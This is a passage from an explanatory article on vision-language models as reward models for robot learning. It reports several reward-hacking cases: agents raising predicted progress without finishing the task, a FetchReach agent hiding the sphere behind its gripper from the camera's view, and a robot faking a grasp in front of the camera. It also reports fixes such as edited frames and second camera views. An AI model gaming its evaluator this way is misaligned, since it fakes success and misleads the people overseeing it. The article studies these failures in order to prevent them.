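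Switching to the largest CLIP model, ViT-bigG-14, fixed the kneeling failure without a change to the prompt. The success rate was 100% with that model and 0% with RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, using two seeds per model. A different description of kneeling might also have worked with a smaller model, but the comparison didn't test this.

These results are three years old, but the smaller models are still used. *MVR* (2026), which builds rewards from video taken from several angles, runs Rocamonde and colleagues' method as a baseline with a ViT-H-14 model. In the 2023 experiments, a model of that size never taught the humanoid to kneel. Using ViT-H-14 is reasonable because it matches the size of *MVR*'s video model, but a poor baseline result may be due more to the encoder's size than to the method.

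Generative models have since solved some tasks that CLIP could not. In the 2025 Stanford course project, Gemma-3, a generative model from Google, reached 100% success on Minigrid and 93% on Taxi, two small grid games on which CLIP had failed. The Minigrid improvement can't be credited to the model alone, because the students also gave Gemma-3 example images with hand-chosen scores. More recently, the *D&A* method ranked robot recordings better with GPT-6 Astra than with Gemini 3 Flash.

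Better recognition has not ended reward hacking. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the reward model's estimate of success with actual success. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the rewards, agents mostly failed by raising the predicted progress without completing the task, much as they did in Gumbsch and colleagues' nut-assembly runs. The specialised model that *SOLE-R1* introduces usually recognised failure, but its rewards were sometimes too flat or noisy to learn from. Lee and colleagues report that even Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, gave the maximum score to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel.

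Luo and colleagues tested whether a second prompt could correct a reward model that confuses two objects. Robometer had barely distinguished the middle drawer from the top one, so they subtracted its score for "open the top drawer" from its score for "open the middle drawer". This made the rewards worse. Successful attempts, which opened the middle drawer, averaged −0.07, while attempts that opened the top drawer averaged +0.02. The successful attempt scored higher in only 19% of comparisons.

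Luo and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the images instead. After each attempt in simulation, their program returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the frames again and scored them with the same model and instruction. Opening the top drawer by mistake no longer looked like progress, because the new frames showed it closed. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, whereas training on ordinary Robometer scores had raised both by similar amounts. When the trained policies ran on a real robot, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 10.8% of trials with the reward from the edited frames and 24.2% with the ordinary one.

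### Lining up with the camera

The Stanford students found a failure that depended on the camera's viewpoint. In FetchReach, a simulated robot arm has to move its gripper to a red sphere. Gemma-3 supplied the reward from a rendered image, and the agent learned to place the gripper on the camera's line of sight to the sphere. The two appeared to touch in the image, although one could be well in front of the other.

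Across 100 random targets, more than 80% of the final positions lay in a narrow corridor along that line. The agent succeeded, by coming within 0.05 units of the sphere, in only 7% of attempts. The students had already solved the task with a conventional reward, so difficulty learning the task did not cause the failure.

The reported cause is the model's poor perception of depth, and tests before training support this. The correlation between the reward and the gripper's closeness to the sphere was 0.6 when the two were at the same depth, but −0.2 when they were separated only in depth.

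But the prompt was also a cause of the failure. The model was instructed to give the negative distance *in pixels* between the gripper and the sphere, which is a distance in the image. It was also instructed to assume that if the sphere was not visible, it must be behind the gripper, and that the gripper was therefore probably close. The prompt therefore rewarded the agent for hiding the sphere behind the gripper. Asking for the distance in three dimensions would have been better, though a single image might not have contained enough information to judge it.

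A little geometry shows why a second camera helps. Let e be the vector from the sphere to the gripper and d a unit vector along the camera's line of sight. Ignoring perspective, the distance visible in the image is

‖e − (e·d)d‖

If the gripper is 0.10 units in front of the sphere along the camera's line of sight, the visible distance between them is 0. A second camera at right angles to the first shows the full 0.10. An agent that has to score well from both views can no longer gain by lining up the gripper and sphere in only one.

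The students used a front view in half of their parallel simulations and a side view in the other half. Success rose from 7% to 41%, and the corridor disappeared. In 95% of attempts the gripper now ended within 0.12 units of the sphere, so at least 54% were near misses. The prompt and model were unchanged, so the improvement is good evidence that the viewpoint caused most of the error. Because training took about 35 hours, the students could do few runs, and they tested the exploit in only this environment.

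Cachet and colleagues found the same ambiguity without training an agent on the score. They searched 2.5 million humanoid poses for the best match to each of their 256 descriptions. In the best match for "holding a blue box" from the front, the humanoid and the box looked close together, but the side views showed them far apart. On average, poses chosen using only the front view scored 0.626 from the front and 0.584 from the left. Poses chosen using three views scored 0.615 and 0.610, which is slightly lower from the front but far more consistent between the two views.

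Their encoder also responded to things unrelated to the task. For "doing a plank", the score dropped substantially when a cube elsewhere in the scene was visible, and the best-scoring pose had the cube out of view. Mentioning the cube in the prompt might have helped. In other cases the encoder treated the horizon as a surface to sit or lie on, and selected poses in which the humanoid floated in the air. Cachet and colleagues suggest adding views from different heights.

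A bad camera angle can mislead even a more capable judge. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, people judged a simulated robot's attempts to grasp an object, and the robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

### Choosing a check

Researchers can check for each of these causes by rescoring recorded frames before they train another agent. The frames need to include both the intended behaviour and the failure. A failure may have more than one cause. For example, if adding "to the right" to the prompt doesn't separate the scores for forward and backward walking, the direction may be missing from the images as well as from the original prompt.

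| Possible cause | Example | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt omits part of the goal | Walker2D walking backwards | Reword the prompt to include it | The intended behaviour now scores higher than the failure |
| The score ignores one of several conditions | Cart under the fire or the water | Swap in the opposite prompt for that condition | The ranking of the frames does not reverse |
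| The model cannot distinguish the goal from similar states | Kneeling with smaller CLIP models | Change the model and keep the prompt | The new model ranks the goal state higher |
| The camera does not show the difference | FetchReach gripper in line with the sphere | Change the view and keep the state | The failure scores much lower from the new angle |
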